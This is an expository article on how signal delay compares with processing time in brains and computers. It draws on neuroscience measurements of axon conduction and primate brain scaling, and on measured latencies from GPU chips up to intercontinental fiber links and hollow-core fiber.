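Anatomists can estimate a myelinated axon's conduction speed without recording any signals, because the speed is roughly proportional to the axon's thickness. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to measure axons from three body donors, sampling the deep tracts that connect distant parts of the cortex. The axons were 0.16 to 9 micrometers thick; most were under 1 micrometer, and a few were far thicker.

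In the nerves of cats, an axon 10 micrometers thick conducts at about 50 m/s. If the same proportion holds in the human brain, a typical axon half a micrometer thick conducts at 2.5 m/s and takes 60 ms to cover 15 cm, which Liewald and colleagues give as the approximate length of the brain's long fibers. The thickest axon they found would take a little over 3 ms. The delay between two distant regions may therefore vary from axon to axon, so the first impulses of a message can arrive over thick axons while most of the others are still on their way.

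This makes electrical measurements hard to interpret. Liewald and colleagues expect them to favor fast axons. The F-TRACT analysis also included only responses that peaked within 80 ms, which would exclude the slowest fibers over long distances. It produced delays for 54% of the possible connections within a hemisphere but only 8% of those between hemispheres. Some of the connections without delays don't exist, but the median delay still describes mostly short and medium distances.

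In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow* (2026), Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues combined stimulation with scans of the fiber tracts in 17 patients. Most connections in the four tracts they studied were slow, and a few were very fast. The axon diameters they calculated from these speeds were comparable to those in post-mortem studies. These results make 13 m/s more plausible as the speed of a fast minority than as a typical speed.

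Some fibers have no myelin and conduct at less than 1 m/s, so a signal would need more than 150 ms to travel 15 cm. These fibers had disintegrated in the tissue Liewald and colleagues examined, but they cite an earlier count in one human brain. It found that unmyelinated fibers made up 16% of the front of the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the hemispheres, and usually less than 5% elsewhere in it. Slow axons are also common within the cortex. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* (Planert, Mittermaier and colleagues, 2025) reports that in slices of human tissue, the latency between two connected neurons rose by 1.7 ms for each millimeter between them, which corresponds to about 0.6 m/s.

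Slow fibers are thin, which saves space, and a large brain with only thick axons would be impossibly big. Liewald and colleagues also suggest that a wide range of delays may be useful. Suppose one sound follows another by 30 ms, and the signal from the first takes 30 ms longer to reach a neuron. The two signals arrive together and can make the neuron fire, whereas the same sounds in the reverse order would not, so the neuron detects a pattern in time. Simulations support the general idea, and one theory uses it to explain how people tell "b" from "p", but none of this shows that the brain needs its slowest fibers.

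### The duration of a step

The nerve impulse, at about 1 ms, is the shortest candidate for a neuron's processing step. The next shortest is the synaptic time constant, for which the F-TRACT model gives medians of 5.8 ms at excitatory synapses and 7.3 ms at inhibitory synapses. These estimates are averages over large groups of cells and depend on the same fit as the axonal delays.

Researchers can measure the membrane time constant more directly in tissue that surgeons have removed from patients. They attach a fine glass pipette to a neuron, inject a small steady current and measure how quickly the voltage settles at its new level. Planert and colleagues did this by fitting an exponential curve to the voltage. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* used cells with time constants of 12 to 22 ms, derived from how their responses to a single input died away. That is close to the macaque average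 of 15 ms. Human neurons may be fast partly because of their membranes. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* reports that the membranes of certain cortical cells store about half the usual charge per unit of area at a given voltage. This would halve the time constant if the resistance stayed the same.

The longer timescales involve many neurons. Gamma rhythms run at roughly 30 to 80 Hz. One cycle lasts 25 ms at 40 Hz, compared with 167 ms for a theta cycle at 6 Hz. A person needs a few hundred milliseconds to report having noticed something. *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* gives a similar range for mental work in general, from tens of milliseconds for processing sensory input to hundreds of milliseconds or more for a decision.

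The table gives the latency ratio for three delays: the F-TRACT median; 20 ms, which 16% of connections exceed; and 50 ms, for the longest connections. The 50 ms figure is an estimate based on a 200 mm fiber, the longest in the scans of five patients in *Critical dynamics in the spread of focal epileptic seizures*. A signal at 3.9 m/s covers that length in 51 ms.

| Processing step | Duration | Ratio at 10.2 ms | Ratio at 20 ms | Ratio at 50 ms |
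|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulse | 1 ms | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Excitatory synaptic time constant | 5.8 ms | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Membrane time constant | 12–22 ms | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–1.7 | 2.3–4.2 |
| Gamma cycle | 25 ms | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Theta cycle | 167 ms | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Conscious report | 300 ms | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The membrane time constant is the best match for a neuron's own processing step, because it limits how long one input can combine with the next. The impulse is only the output of that step, and the synaptic time constant describes the effect of a single input. Theta cycles and conscious reports are unsuitable because they involve many neurons exchanging signals. Their durations already include many conduction delays, so a single delay will look short beside them however slow the signals are.

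Some evidence supports a shorter step. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* describes an experiment in which human neurons fired irregularly, about 10 to 15 times a second, while researchers added a weak oscillating current. The timing of the impulses followed the oscillation at up to 1,000 cycles per second. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* attributes this kind of speed partly to sodium channels that recover quickly after an impulse. A neuron can therefore react to a change in its input within about a millisecond. But the change only makes an impulse slightly more or less likely, and a cell that fires 15 times a second is silent for nearly all of the 1,000 cycles in that second. A large group of neurons could follow the oscillation together, so a step of a few milliseconds may be reasonable for groups.

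With the membrane time constant as the step, the ratio is a little under 1 for a median connection and about 2 to 4 for the longest ones, well inside Sandberg's rough range of 0.1 to 10. A typical thin axon 15 cm long has a delay of 60 ms and a ratio of about 3 to 5, and an unmyelinated one of the same length has a ratio of at least 7. Neurons respond to whatever has arrived, so signals from far away are a few steps old. If neurons instead had to wait at every step for a signal with a ratio of 3, they would be idle three quarters of the time. A working mind can clearly tolerate lags of a few steps, though the brain provides no evidence about lags of thousands.

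### Slower steps in association areas

The length of the step varies across the cortex. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* (Gao, van den Brink and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a minute of resting activity from electrodes in 106 patients. It measured how long the signal at each site took for its correlation with its own earlier values to fall to 37%. This time ranged from about 10 to 50 ms. It was shortest in areas for movement, touch and early vision, and longest in association areas, which combine information from several sources.

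Other methods show the same order of brain areas. In the F-TRACT data, synaptic time constants were shorter in sensory and motor areas than in most of frontal and parietal cortex. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* found slower activity in association areas in brain scans of two groups of 565 and 729 young people. These scans track blood flow, which changes far too slowly to time a neuron, so only the order of the areas is relevant here.

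If these timescales are used as the step, the ratio of a 10 ms delay to the step is 1 in the fastest areas and 0.2 in the slowest. Areas that depend most on distant signals may therefore be the least affected when those signals are late. The step can also change from moment to moment. Gao and colleagues found that timescales in the prefrontal cortex lengthened while people held something in working memory. These timescales are properties of local networks, however, and feedback among neurons can lengthen them without slowing any single cell. In macaques, timescales measured from impulses were about ten times as long as those measured from the combined currents of many cells.

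### Delays over several connections

Each of these delays is for a single connection, but most communication across the brain probably takes several. According to Neuroscience News' *Distant Regions of the Human Brain Are Wired Together*, researchers estimate that the tract between Broca's and Wernicke's areas has 130 million axons, of which only 1 to 2 million join the two areas directly. Their model predicts that many other long links run through intermediate stops, including the link from the hippocampus to the frontal cortex that people need to recall memories.

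Each neuron along a path adds processing time. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* reports that activity in the mouse brain takes 10 ms to spread from the touch area to the neighboring motor area. The route includes several synapses, and the effective speed is only 0.14 m/s. In the human brain, a median axonal delay plus one membrane time constant is 22 to 32 ms. A path of three connections would then take roughly 65 to 100 ms, or four to six membrane time constants.

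Multiplying by three assumes that every connection has the median delay. Longer tracts tend to be faster, which would shorten the total delay on a long route. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* estimated delays from scans and from magnetic sensors outside the head, a method that also works in healthy volunteers. The delays varied much less than they would have if signals traveled at the same speed in every tract. But a route over thin axons could take far longer. With median delays, a round trip over three connections each way would take about 130 to 200 ms, close to the length of one theta cycle.

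## What happens to the ratio as brains get larger

The human measurements cover only one size of brain, but brain volume varies across mammals by a factor of about 17,000, according to *The brain timewise* (2015). If neurons work at about the same speed in all these brains, comparing them amounts to a natural experiment in which signals travel farther while the processing step takes the same time.

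Neurons in larger and smaller brains seem to work at similar speeds. The mean membrane time constant in the macaque motor cortex is 15 ms, within the human range of 12 to 22 ms, although *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) puts the weight of a macaque's brain at 95 grams and a human's at 1,350 grams. *The brain and its time* (2021) describes similar firing patterns in recordings from monkeys, cats, rats and mice, whose neurons fired regularly in motor areas, randomly in visual areas and in bursts in the prefrontal cortex. Because these recordings compare firing patterns rather than speeds, they are only indirect evidence that neurons work at similar speeds.

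If the step is fixed, the latency ratio changes only when the delay changes. A brain with eight times the volume and the same shape is twice as long, because length grows with the cube root of volume. If conduction velocity stayed constant, its delays would double, and so would its ratio.

### Thicker axons, more myelin and their cost

A larger brain can offset the extra distance with thicker axons or with more myelin. Innocenti (2017), in *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, gives the usual formula for the speed of a myelinated axon,

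$$V = \frac{5.5}{g}\,d, \qquad g = \frac{d}{D},$$

where $V$ is in meters per second, $d$ is the width of the axon in micrometers, and $D$ is its width with the sheath. The formula reduces to 5.5 m/s for every micrometer of total width. The ratio $g$ is about 0.7 in both mice and monkeys, so a thicker axon also has a thicker sheath.

Thickening a bare axon speeds up its impulses less than thickening a myelinated one. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its impulses by only about 40%, as physiologists expect in an axon without myelin, where speed grows with the square root of width. Adding myelin is more effective. In *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, Basu, Appukuttan and colleagues (2022) measured excitatory axons that cross between the hemispheres in mice. The myelinated axons averaged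 0.68 micrometers across and the bare ones 0.45, and impulses in the bare axons arrived considerably later in the team's simulations. But myelin can be added to each axon only once, so after most of the long axons have it, a brain that keeps growing has to rely on thickness.

Thicker axons take up a great deal of room. Suppose a brain doubles in length and keeps its delays constant. Its axons must conduct twice as fast, so they must be twice as wide, with four times the cross-section. They are also twice as long, so each has eight times the volume. The brain's volume also grows eightfold, so everything would still fit if the number of long axons stayed the same. In primates, however, neurons pack almost as densely in large brains as in small ones, so the larger brain has about eight times as many neurons. If the number of long axons grows in proportion, they need 64 times the volume in a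 brain only eight times as big.

Even if the axons did not thicken, they would need 16 times the volume. Hofman finds that white matter, the tissue made up of long axons, grows as the 1.24 power of brain volume in monkeys, apes and humans, so a brain 8 times larger has only about 13 times as much. The increase is smaller because larger brains leave out some connections. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (2014) cites calculations by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues that a smaller proportion of cortical neurons connect through the white matter in larger primate brains.

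White matter still takes up a larger share of larger brains, from 9% in pygmy marmosets to about 35% in humans. Hofman's curve predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimeters. He argues that processing capacity peaks at around 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the human volume, and that further growth makes a brain less efficient. This is an extrapolation, since no primate has a brain that large. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, told Scientific American that if the corpus callosum grew fast enough to keep both the connections and the delays constant, it would push the hemispheres apart and lengthen the paths it was meant to speed up.

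### Calculated delays between the hemispheres

Most comparisons of delay across species use the corpus callosum. Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates*, studied it in macaques, chimpanzees and humans. They injected the macaques with tracers, substances that travel along axons, to find which areas of cortex the axons connect. They calculated conduction velocity from axon width, and delay from velocity and path length. The axons linking the two hemispheres were thin between prefrontal areas and between parietal areas, and thicker between the primary areas for movement, touch and vision.

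Axons were slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, because chimpanzees have more large ones, but they were no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. From macaque to human, the expected delay between the hemispheres doubles, while the cube root of brain mass increases by a factor of 2.4, so the thicker axons make up for only a small part of the added distance.

The range of delays grows about threefold, more than the delays themselves. This can happen when a few axons thicken and the rest do not. Delays in the fast axons then increase only a little as the brain grows, while delays in the slow ones increase a lot, so the gap between them grows by a larger factor than either delay. Signals in a human brain therefore arrive later on average and more spread out in time. Caminiti and colleagues suggest this could affect rhythms that depend on signals going back and forth between the hemispheres.

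*The corpus callosum in primates* (Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison to 14 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. It used electron microscope measurements of myelinated axons to calculate crossing times, which ranged across species from 11 to 38 ms for axons of median width and from 3 to 9 ms for those at the 95th percentile. Most axons in every species were less than a micrometer wide, so most signals between the hemispheres travel at about the same speed in a small monkey as in a human.

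Michael Timothy Bennett reanalyzed these data in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026), using the corrected table that Phillips and colleagues published in *Correction to ‘The corpus callosum in primates’* (2015). The table covers 15 individuals from the 14 species. Their brain masses vary 148-fold, compared with the 97-fold range in the original abstract, while the delay varies 3.36-fold for median axons and 3.12-fold for fast ones. Bennett fitted a power law, in which delay is proportional to brain mass raised to some exponent. The exponent is 0.224 for median axons (uncertainty interval 0.168 to 0.283) and 0.197 for fast axons (0.116 to 0.289).

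The exponent would be one third if conduction velocity stayed constant and delay rose in proportion to length, and zero if faster conduction fully offset the added length. Both of Bennett's intervals exclude both values. Length alone would have multiplied the delay by 5.3, the cube root of 148. The median delay rose only 3.36-fold, so conduction velocity must have risen about 1.6-fold, far short of the 5.3-fold increase needed to keep the delay constant.

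| Comparison | Brain mass | Length alone | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque to human (Caminiti and colleagues) | 14-fold | 2.4-fold | about 2-fold |
| Across 14 primate species, median axons (Bennett) | 148-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Across 14 primate species, fast axons (Bennett) | 148-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.1-fold |

The length column assumes that all these brains have the same shape, which is only roughly true. Bennett also did not correct for shared ancestry. Closely related species resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits, so the 15 animals provide fewer than 15 independent observations, and the intervals are too narrow.

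If the step is a membrane time constant of 15 ms, the delays Phillips and colleagues calculated give a ratio of 0.7 to 2.5 for median axons and 0.2 to 0.6 for fast ones. The ratio gets worse as primate brains get larger, but it stays within the range found within a single human brain.

### Recorded delays

Skoven, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, recorded signals in rats. They stimulated the motor cortex on one side and looked for the first response on the other side between 1 and 9 ms later. That window overlaps the 3 to 9 ms that Phillips and colleagues calculated for fast axons in primates, although a human brain is nearly nine times as long as a rat's, which weighs about 2 grams. The window is too wide for a precise comparison, and the rat times were recorded while the primate times were calculated.

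The experiment is more useful for explaining how calculations and recordings can disagree. The team used a virus to make neurons on one side of rats' motor cortex sensitive to light, switched those neurons on with a laser, and timed the first response on the other side. Thirteen rats gave usable results. The team then measured axons in some of the same rats, using brain scans and an electron microscope.

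Preparing tissue for the microscope usually dries it, which shrinks the axons. Skoven and colleagues compared tissue prepared this way with frozen samples from other rats and estimated the shrinkage at 37%. An axon's real width is then about 1.6 times its measured width, and a calculated delay of 25 ms falls to 16 ms. Shrinkage makes calculated delays too long, but if it is the same in every species, it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Delays calculated from scans are too short, because scans are most sensitive to thick axons. For the rats, the widths from scans implied crossing times shorter than the recorded ones.

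Recorded delays include the response time of the receiving cells, which makes small and large brains look more alike than they are. If the travel times in two brains were 2 ms and 10 ms, adding a fixed delay of 5 ms to both would reduce a fivefold difference to about twofold. Human recordings are also biased toward fast axons, but this was apparently not a problem in the rats, where the timing of the first response matched axons of the most common width.

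Behavioral tests in people also suggest short crossing times. The psychologist Albert Poffenberger devised a test in which a person responds with one hand to something that appears on the left or the right. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the hand on that side. When the stimulus and the hand belong to different hemispheres, the signal has to cross, and the response comes 3 to 5 ms later. The difference is much greater in people without a corpus callosum. Innocenti compares these results with calculated delays of 10 ms between prefrontal and motor areas, 12 to 13 ms between parietal areas, and longer still between visual areas. One explanation for the shorter measured times is that the first impulses to arrive trigger the response. The 3 to 5 ms difference fits the fast axons that Phillips and colleagues measured but is far too short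 for the median ones.

Measured crossing times can therefore be short even when calculated ones are long. The fastest crossing times differ by only a few milliseconds between primate species, but typical axons lag further behind the fastest ones as brains grow. From rodents to monkeys, myelin may also have offset some of the delay from the added distance. Innocenti describes how, over development and evolution, the number of myelinated axons rose and a group of thick axons appeared.

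### Ringo's conjecture about specialized hemispheres

A brain could also respond to longer delays by depending less on distant signals. Ringo and colleagues proposed this in *Time is of the essence* (1994). They estimated that an average myelinated axon between the two human temporal lobes has a one-way delay of more than 25 ms. Thick axons are faster but too few to carry detailed information. One crossing might be tolerable, but some computations need many, because groups of neurons pass signals back and forth until their activity settles. Ten round trips would take at least half a second in travel time alone. A brain can avoid this delay by keeping all the neurons for such a task in one hemisphere. If related tasks share neurons and are located in the same hemisphere, the hemispheres come to specialize. Ringo and colleagues predicted that elephants, whales and dolphins would also have highly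 specialized hemispheres.

CARTA's *Corpus Callosum Size* reports that across 11 species of monkeys and apes, the corpus callosum grows more slowly than the cortex it connects, and that humans have the smallest callosum relative to brain size. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* describes the same relative decline in callosal fibers across rats, rabbits, cats, dogs, cows, horses and humans. It also cites Hopkins and Rilling, who found in brain scans of 45 primates that anatomical asymmetry was associated with the relative size of the callosum.

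None of this isolates delay as the cause. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that large brains specialize because they can't keep every neuron as well connected as in smaller brains. Their neurons form dense local groups with few links between them, and specialized hemispheres reduce the number of long axons. A brain short of space would do this even if its signals were instantaneous. Researchers also dispute the effect of the callosum. Basu and colleagues explain that if it mainly shares information between the hemispheres, more fibers should make them more alike, but if it lets each hemisphere inhibit the other, more fibers should make them more different.

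The most direct test, *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023), gave a mixed result. It covered hand or paw preference in 28 species, from mice to humans. If long delays make hemispheres specialize, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals without a preference. But neither brain mass nor the number of neurons predicted the proportion of individuals without a clear preference, which averaged 30%. Larger-brained species had more right-handed individuals, as predicted, but fewer left-handed ones, contrary to prediction. Two of the six preregistered hypotheses held up.

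Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social life may explain the shift to the right, since animals that have to coordinate with one another benefit from favoring the same side. Signal delay gives no reason to prefer one side to the other. Handedness is a weak test of Ringo's idea, though, because the idea concerns tasks that need many crossings, and reaching for food may not be one. The sample also overrepresented primates and included no elephants or whales. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* (2021) notes that nobody has yet comprehensively studied specialized functions across primate brains. Ringo's conjecture remains plausible, but anatomy supports it better than behavior does.

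### Rhythms that stay the same

Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, found that the whole hierarchy of brain rhythms is very similar across mammals, but heart rate and breathing slow down as animals get larger. Under Shainline's one-cycle condition, a larger brain would need slower rhythms unless its signals sped up. Mammalian brains vary 17,000-fold in volume, or 26-fold in length, so at a constant signal speed, a 40 Hz rhythm in the smallest mammal would have to slow to about 1.5 Hz in the largest.

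*The brain timewise* summarizes two reasons that Buzsáki and colleagues give. Neurons and small circuits have their own natural speeds, which limit how signals can combine and how synapses learn. Muscles also contract at similar speeds in all mammals, so a brain that ran much slower would be badly matched to its body. Neither reason depends on how far apart the parts of the system are.

Because the rhythms are preserved, the growing delays are harder to accommodate. At 40 Hz, where a cycle lasts 25 ms, the median delays from Phillips and colleagues range from 0.4 to 1.5 cycles across primates. A typical axon in the largest primate brains is therefore too slow to carry a signal between the hemispheres within one cycle. The fast axons need at most 9 ms, about a third of a cycle. According to Buzsáki and colleagues, thick, long-range axons help keep the timing. A small number of them may be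 enough to coordinate the hemispheres while most of the information arrives later. Even the longest of the median delays fits within a 6 Hz theta cycle.

Theta in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, is a partial exception. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* (2026) puts theta's peak frequency at about 5 to 12 Hz in mice and rats and 3 to 7 Hz in bats, rabbits, cats and primates. It links the difference to brain size and suggests that a slower rhythm helps to coordinate distant circuits without slowing local ones. But bats also have the slower rhythm, and their brains are no larger than a rat's, so size can't be the only cause. Even if it were, it would have lowered the frequency by less than half.

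Perception does not slow down much either. Ramezani (2026), in *Causal Event Networks*, points out that mammals with very different brain sizes perceive things over tens to hundreds of milliseconds. He proposes that larger brains do more work in parallel and add few sequential steps. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the steady rhythms and the shift toward local connections.

### Elephants

Scientific American reports that an elephant's brain is five million times the size of a honeybee's, which weighs about a milligram, and that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. Length scales with the cube root of volume, which here gives a factor of about 170, so the greater distance is enough to explain the longer delay. The article says that long delays, including those between brain and foot, force elephants to rely less on reflexes, move more slowly and plan each step.

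An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, 3.7 times as much as a human's. Bennett's exponent would make its callosal delays about a third longer than ours. If conduction velocity did not increase with brain size, they would be about 55% longer. Neither figure comes from recordings in elephants, and the exponent comes only from primates. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that neurons in elephants and whales are farther apart than in primates and that their impulses travel much more slowly, which would make the delays longer still. The article describes both animals as reasonably smart but their brains as less efficient.

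Slower communication may well reduce a mind's ability without dividing it. Scientific American describes a study of 29 healthy people in which those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. This is weak evidence because the study was small and found only a correlation, but it concerns the kind of loss of ability that a larger brain would face.

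Mammals seem to have coped with a rising ratio by processing more information locally and reserving a few fast axons for urgent signals. They have done so only over a narrow range. The ratio for median callosal axons rises only about threefold from the smallest primate brain to the largest, and across all mammals, length alone could raise it no more than 26-fold. With one clock cycle as the step, the ratio for a data center 100 meters across is several hundred times that of any callosal axon in these studies, and the ratio for a planet-sized computer is around a hundred million times that of any of those axons.

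## Measured delays in computers, from the chip to the planet

Signals in real computers are slower than light in fiber. The gap is widest inside a chip, where the measured delay is several hundred times the travel time of light, and narrowest on some routes between continents, where the delay is about a third longer. Most of the short-range measurements come from graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on.

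### From one side of a chip to the other

A large GPU contains many small processing units that share a memory called the L2 cache. The cache has two halves, so every unit has a near half and a far half. Liu, Chen and Carlson (2026), in *DGNA*, had one unit load data into the cache and then counted the clock cycles another unit needed to read it. On Nvidia's H100, a read took 295 cycles from the near half and 470 from the far half. On the older A100, it took 218 and 379. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that L2 reads on the related H800 take from about 265 to 502 cycles, while reads from a unit's private memory take about 30.

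A read from the far half of an H100 is a round trip, so the one-way delay is about 235 cycles, or 0.12 microseconds at 2 GHz. Light in glass would cross a 3 cm chip in 0.15 nanoseconds. The 235 cycles include some time for looking up the data. That lookup should take the same time in both halves, so the 175-cycle difference between their read times is a better measure of the crossing itself, at nearly 90 cycles each way.

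Both figures are far above the ratios of 0.3 to 2 that follow from Sandberg's and Végh's assumptions about chips. Sandberg and Végh considered only a signal running along a wire, but a real request also passes through switching circuits. GPUs compensate for the delay by running very many tasks at once, so that some compute while others wait for data.

### Between the chips in a rack

Nvidia's GB200 system connects 72 GPUs in one rack. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) measured the delay between two GPUs by bouncing a value back and forth, subtracting the time each chip spent on its own cache, and halving the rest. The one-way delay was 0.79 microseconds. Light in glass takes 10 nanoseconds to travel 2 meters, so if the GPUs are that far apart, distance accounts for little more than 1% of the delay.

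GPUs that share the work on one model often have to add up their partial results and give every GPU the total. With Nvidia's older software, this operation took 11.0 microseconds for small messages on four GPUs, because the data went from one GPU to the next around a ring. Shen and colleagues reduced it to 2.37 microseconds. In their version, each GPU sends its data to all the others at once. The receiving GPU detects the data's arrival from the data itself, so the GPUs no longer need a "barrier", a pause of more than a microsecond in which each waits for a signal from all the others.

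With the faster software, a 70-billion-parameter language model took 8.7% less time to produce each token (a short word or part of one). Shen and colleagues calculate that the hardware would need at least 1.4 microseconds to do the operation. They call this limit the "speed of light", though light would need less than a hundredth of that time.

### Across a data center and between its buildings

Messages between racks pass through network switches. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier latency measurements from six supercomputers and cloud services. The lowest latencies were between 1.2 and 3.6 microseconds on five of them and 17 microseconds on Amazon's cloud. Light takes 0.5 microseconds to travel through 100 meters of fiber. The highest latencies varied much more, from 4.6 microseconds on one system to 610 on another. Congestion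 is one cause of such delays, because a message may have to wait behind others, and a long wait can add far more time than any cable in the building.

In a moderately sized cluster, path length may hardly matter. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026) found identical round-trip times for two H100 machines attached to the same switch and for two whose messages had to cross the network's upper layer.

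Distance matters more in Meta's network for over 100,000 GPUs, which spans several nearby buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with latency within a rack, latency is 7 times as high to another rack, 15 times as high to another zone of the same building, and 30 times as high to another building. Si and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to accumulated switch delays and longer cables. If latency within a rack is 2 microseconds, a guess based on the supercomputers above, the latencies to these destinations would be 14, 30 and 60 microseconds. A 3 km cable would account for only 15 of the 60 microseconds. They also found that copying data through temporary buffers could double the transfer time between two machines, so they redesigned their software to avoid the copying.

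Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck inside the company's new Fairwater data centers, which have two stories to shorten the cables. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds that even tens of meters of extra fiber cause a measurable delay, because the GPUs exchange data so often.

Bonato and colleagues' model suggests that this effect is small. They recorded real training runs, including which operations had to wait for which, and calculated the shortest possible running time at different latencies. One recording covered a training step (one update of a model's parameters) of xAI's Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs. At high latencies, the slowest chain of operations in this step included about 22,500 messages between machines, sent one after another. An extra 20 meters of fiber adds 0.1 microseconds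 to each message, or about 2 milliseconds to a step that takes about 11 seconds. Microsoft also says that shorter cables improve bandwidth, reliability and cost, which may be better reasons for the second story.

### Between cities and continents

Microsoft's *Azure network latency* gives median round-trip times between the company's cloud regions over 30 days in June 2025. The table compares some of them with the time a round trip would take through straight fiber. The distances are approximate and follow the Earth's surface.

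| Route | Distance | Round trip, straight fiber | Measured round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions in Canberra | under 50 km | under 0.5 ms | 3–4 ms |
| London to Cardiff | 200 km | 2 ms | 7 ms |
| Virginia to California | 4,000 km | 40 ms | 70–74 ms |
| Virginia to London | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 78–79 ms |
| Johannesburg to Sydney | 11,000 km | 110 ms | 382 ms |
| London to Auckland | 18,300 km | 183 ms | 266 ms |
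| São Paulo to Tokyo | 18,500 km | 185 ms | 271 ms |

The two Canberra regions are so close that nearly all of the delay between them must come from equipment, software or indirect cable routes. Straight-line distance accounts for about 30% of the delay between London and Cardiff, about 55% across the United States and nearly 70% between London and Auckland.

Much of the remaining delay on long routes probably also comes from distance, since cables follow coasts, railways and existing landing sites. A signal from Virginia reaches London almost as quickly as it reaches California. Johannesburg–Sydney is the most extreme case, at 3.5 times the minimum. Its 382 ms is almost exactly the sum of Microsoft's figures for Johannesburg to Marseille (153 ms) and Marseille to Sydney (230 ms), so the traffic probably goes through southern France, and a direct cable would reduce the delay far more than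 a faster switch would.

### Hollow fiber, radio and satellites

Hollow-core fiber carries light through a central channel of air or another gas, where it travels faster than in glass. This shortens the delay over the same route by about a third. Lightwave's *Hollow Core Fiber* describes a field trial in Madrid in which the round trip over 1.386 km was 4.287 microseconds shorter than in ordinary fiber, a reduction of more than 30% and close to the most that physics allows.

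Microsoft already uses hollow-core fiber for customer traffic. *The Deployment of Hollow Core Fiber (HCF) in Azure's Network* (Forster, Gaudette and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes of more than 20 km each between two data centers in the same city. Over 20 km, the fiber should save about 33 microseconds each way. TechSpot's *New hollow-core fiber outperforms glass* reports that about 1,200 km is in service, with 15,000 km planned.

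Longer hollow-core links are still at the laboratory stage. In *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission*, Hong, Ali and colleagues (2025) sent signals repeatedly around a loop of about 360 km, for total distances of up to 11,154 km. The link carried 25.6 terabits per second over 1,439 km but only 10.3 terabits per second beyond 6,000 km. If hollow-core fiber replaced all the conventional fiber between London and Auckland, the round trip would fall from 266 ms to about 180 ms.

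Radio also travels at nearly the full speed of light, and a chain of towers can follow a straighter line than a cable. A straight radio link over 4,000 km would have a one-way delay of 13 ms, compared with about 36 ms on Microsoft's network. Radio links across an ocean need satellites instead of towers. A signal relayed from London to Auckland by satellites 550 km up would travel about 21,000 km in 70 ms, roughly half the 133 ms it takes now. From London to Cardiff, the satellite route would be slower than the existing fiber because the signal would have to climb 550 km and come back down. These radio times are minimums, since real relays zigzag and process the signal at each stop.

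Light in a vacuum would take 61 ms to follow the Earth's surface from London to Auckland by the shortest path, so no engineering can make that route more than about 2.2 times as fast as it is today. By contrast, Shen and colleagues made an operation inside a rack more than four times as fast just by changing the software.

### Networks that join distant AI data centers

AI companies have begun to train single models across several sites, mostly because one site can't supply enough land and power. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) reports that such systems can span hundreds to thousands of kilometers, with latencies of tens of milliseconds between sites.

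According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), latency was already affecting the performance of its GPU clusters, so the company looked for land near existing data centers and searched farther out only as needed. It has separate equipment for links of up to 3 km, up to 10 km and beyond. The first links were all under 150 km, the distance after which signals need amplifier stations, so light crosses them in less than 0.75 ms.

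Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that will connect tens of thousands of GPUs in several buildings. Links between regions in this type of network carry 16 to 48 petabits per second (a petabit is a million gigabits). At 16 petabits per second, 100 km of fiber holds about a terabyte of data in transit. If a switch signals the sender to pause, the data already in the fiber still arrives, so Meta uses switches with large memories on its long links.

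Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that joins two Fairwater sites so they can train one model together. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the distance between the sites at roughly 700 miles (1,130 km). Light would cover that distance in 5.6 ms through straight fiber. Microsoft advertises "thousands of miles in milliseconds", although light takes 8 ms to travel each thousand miles of fiber.

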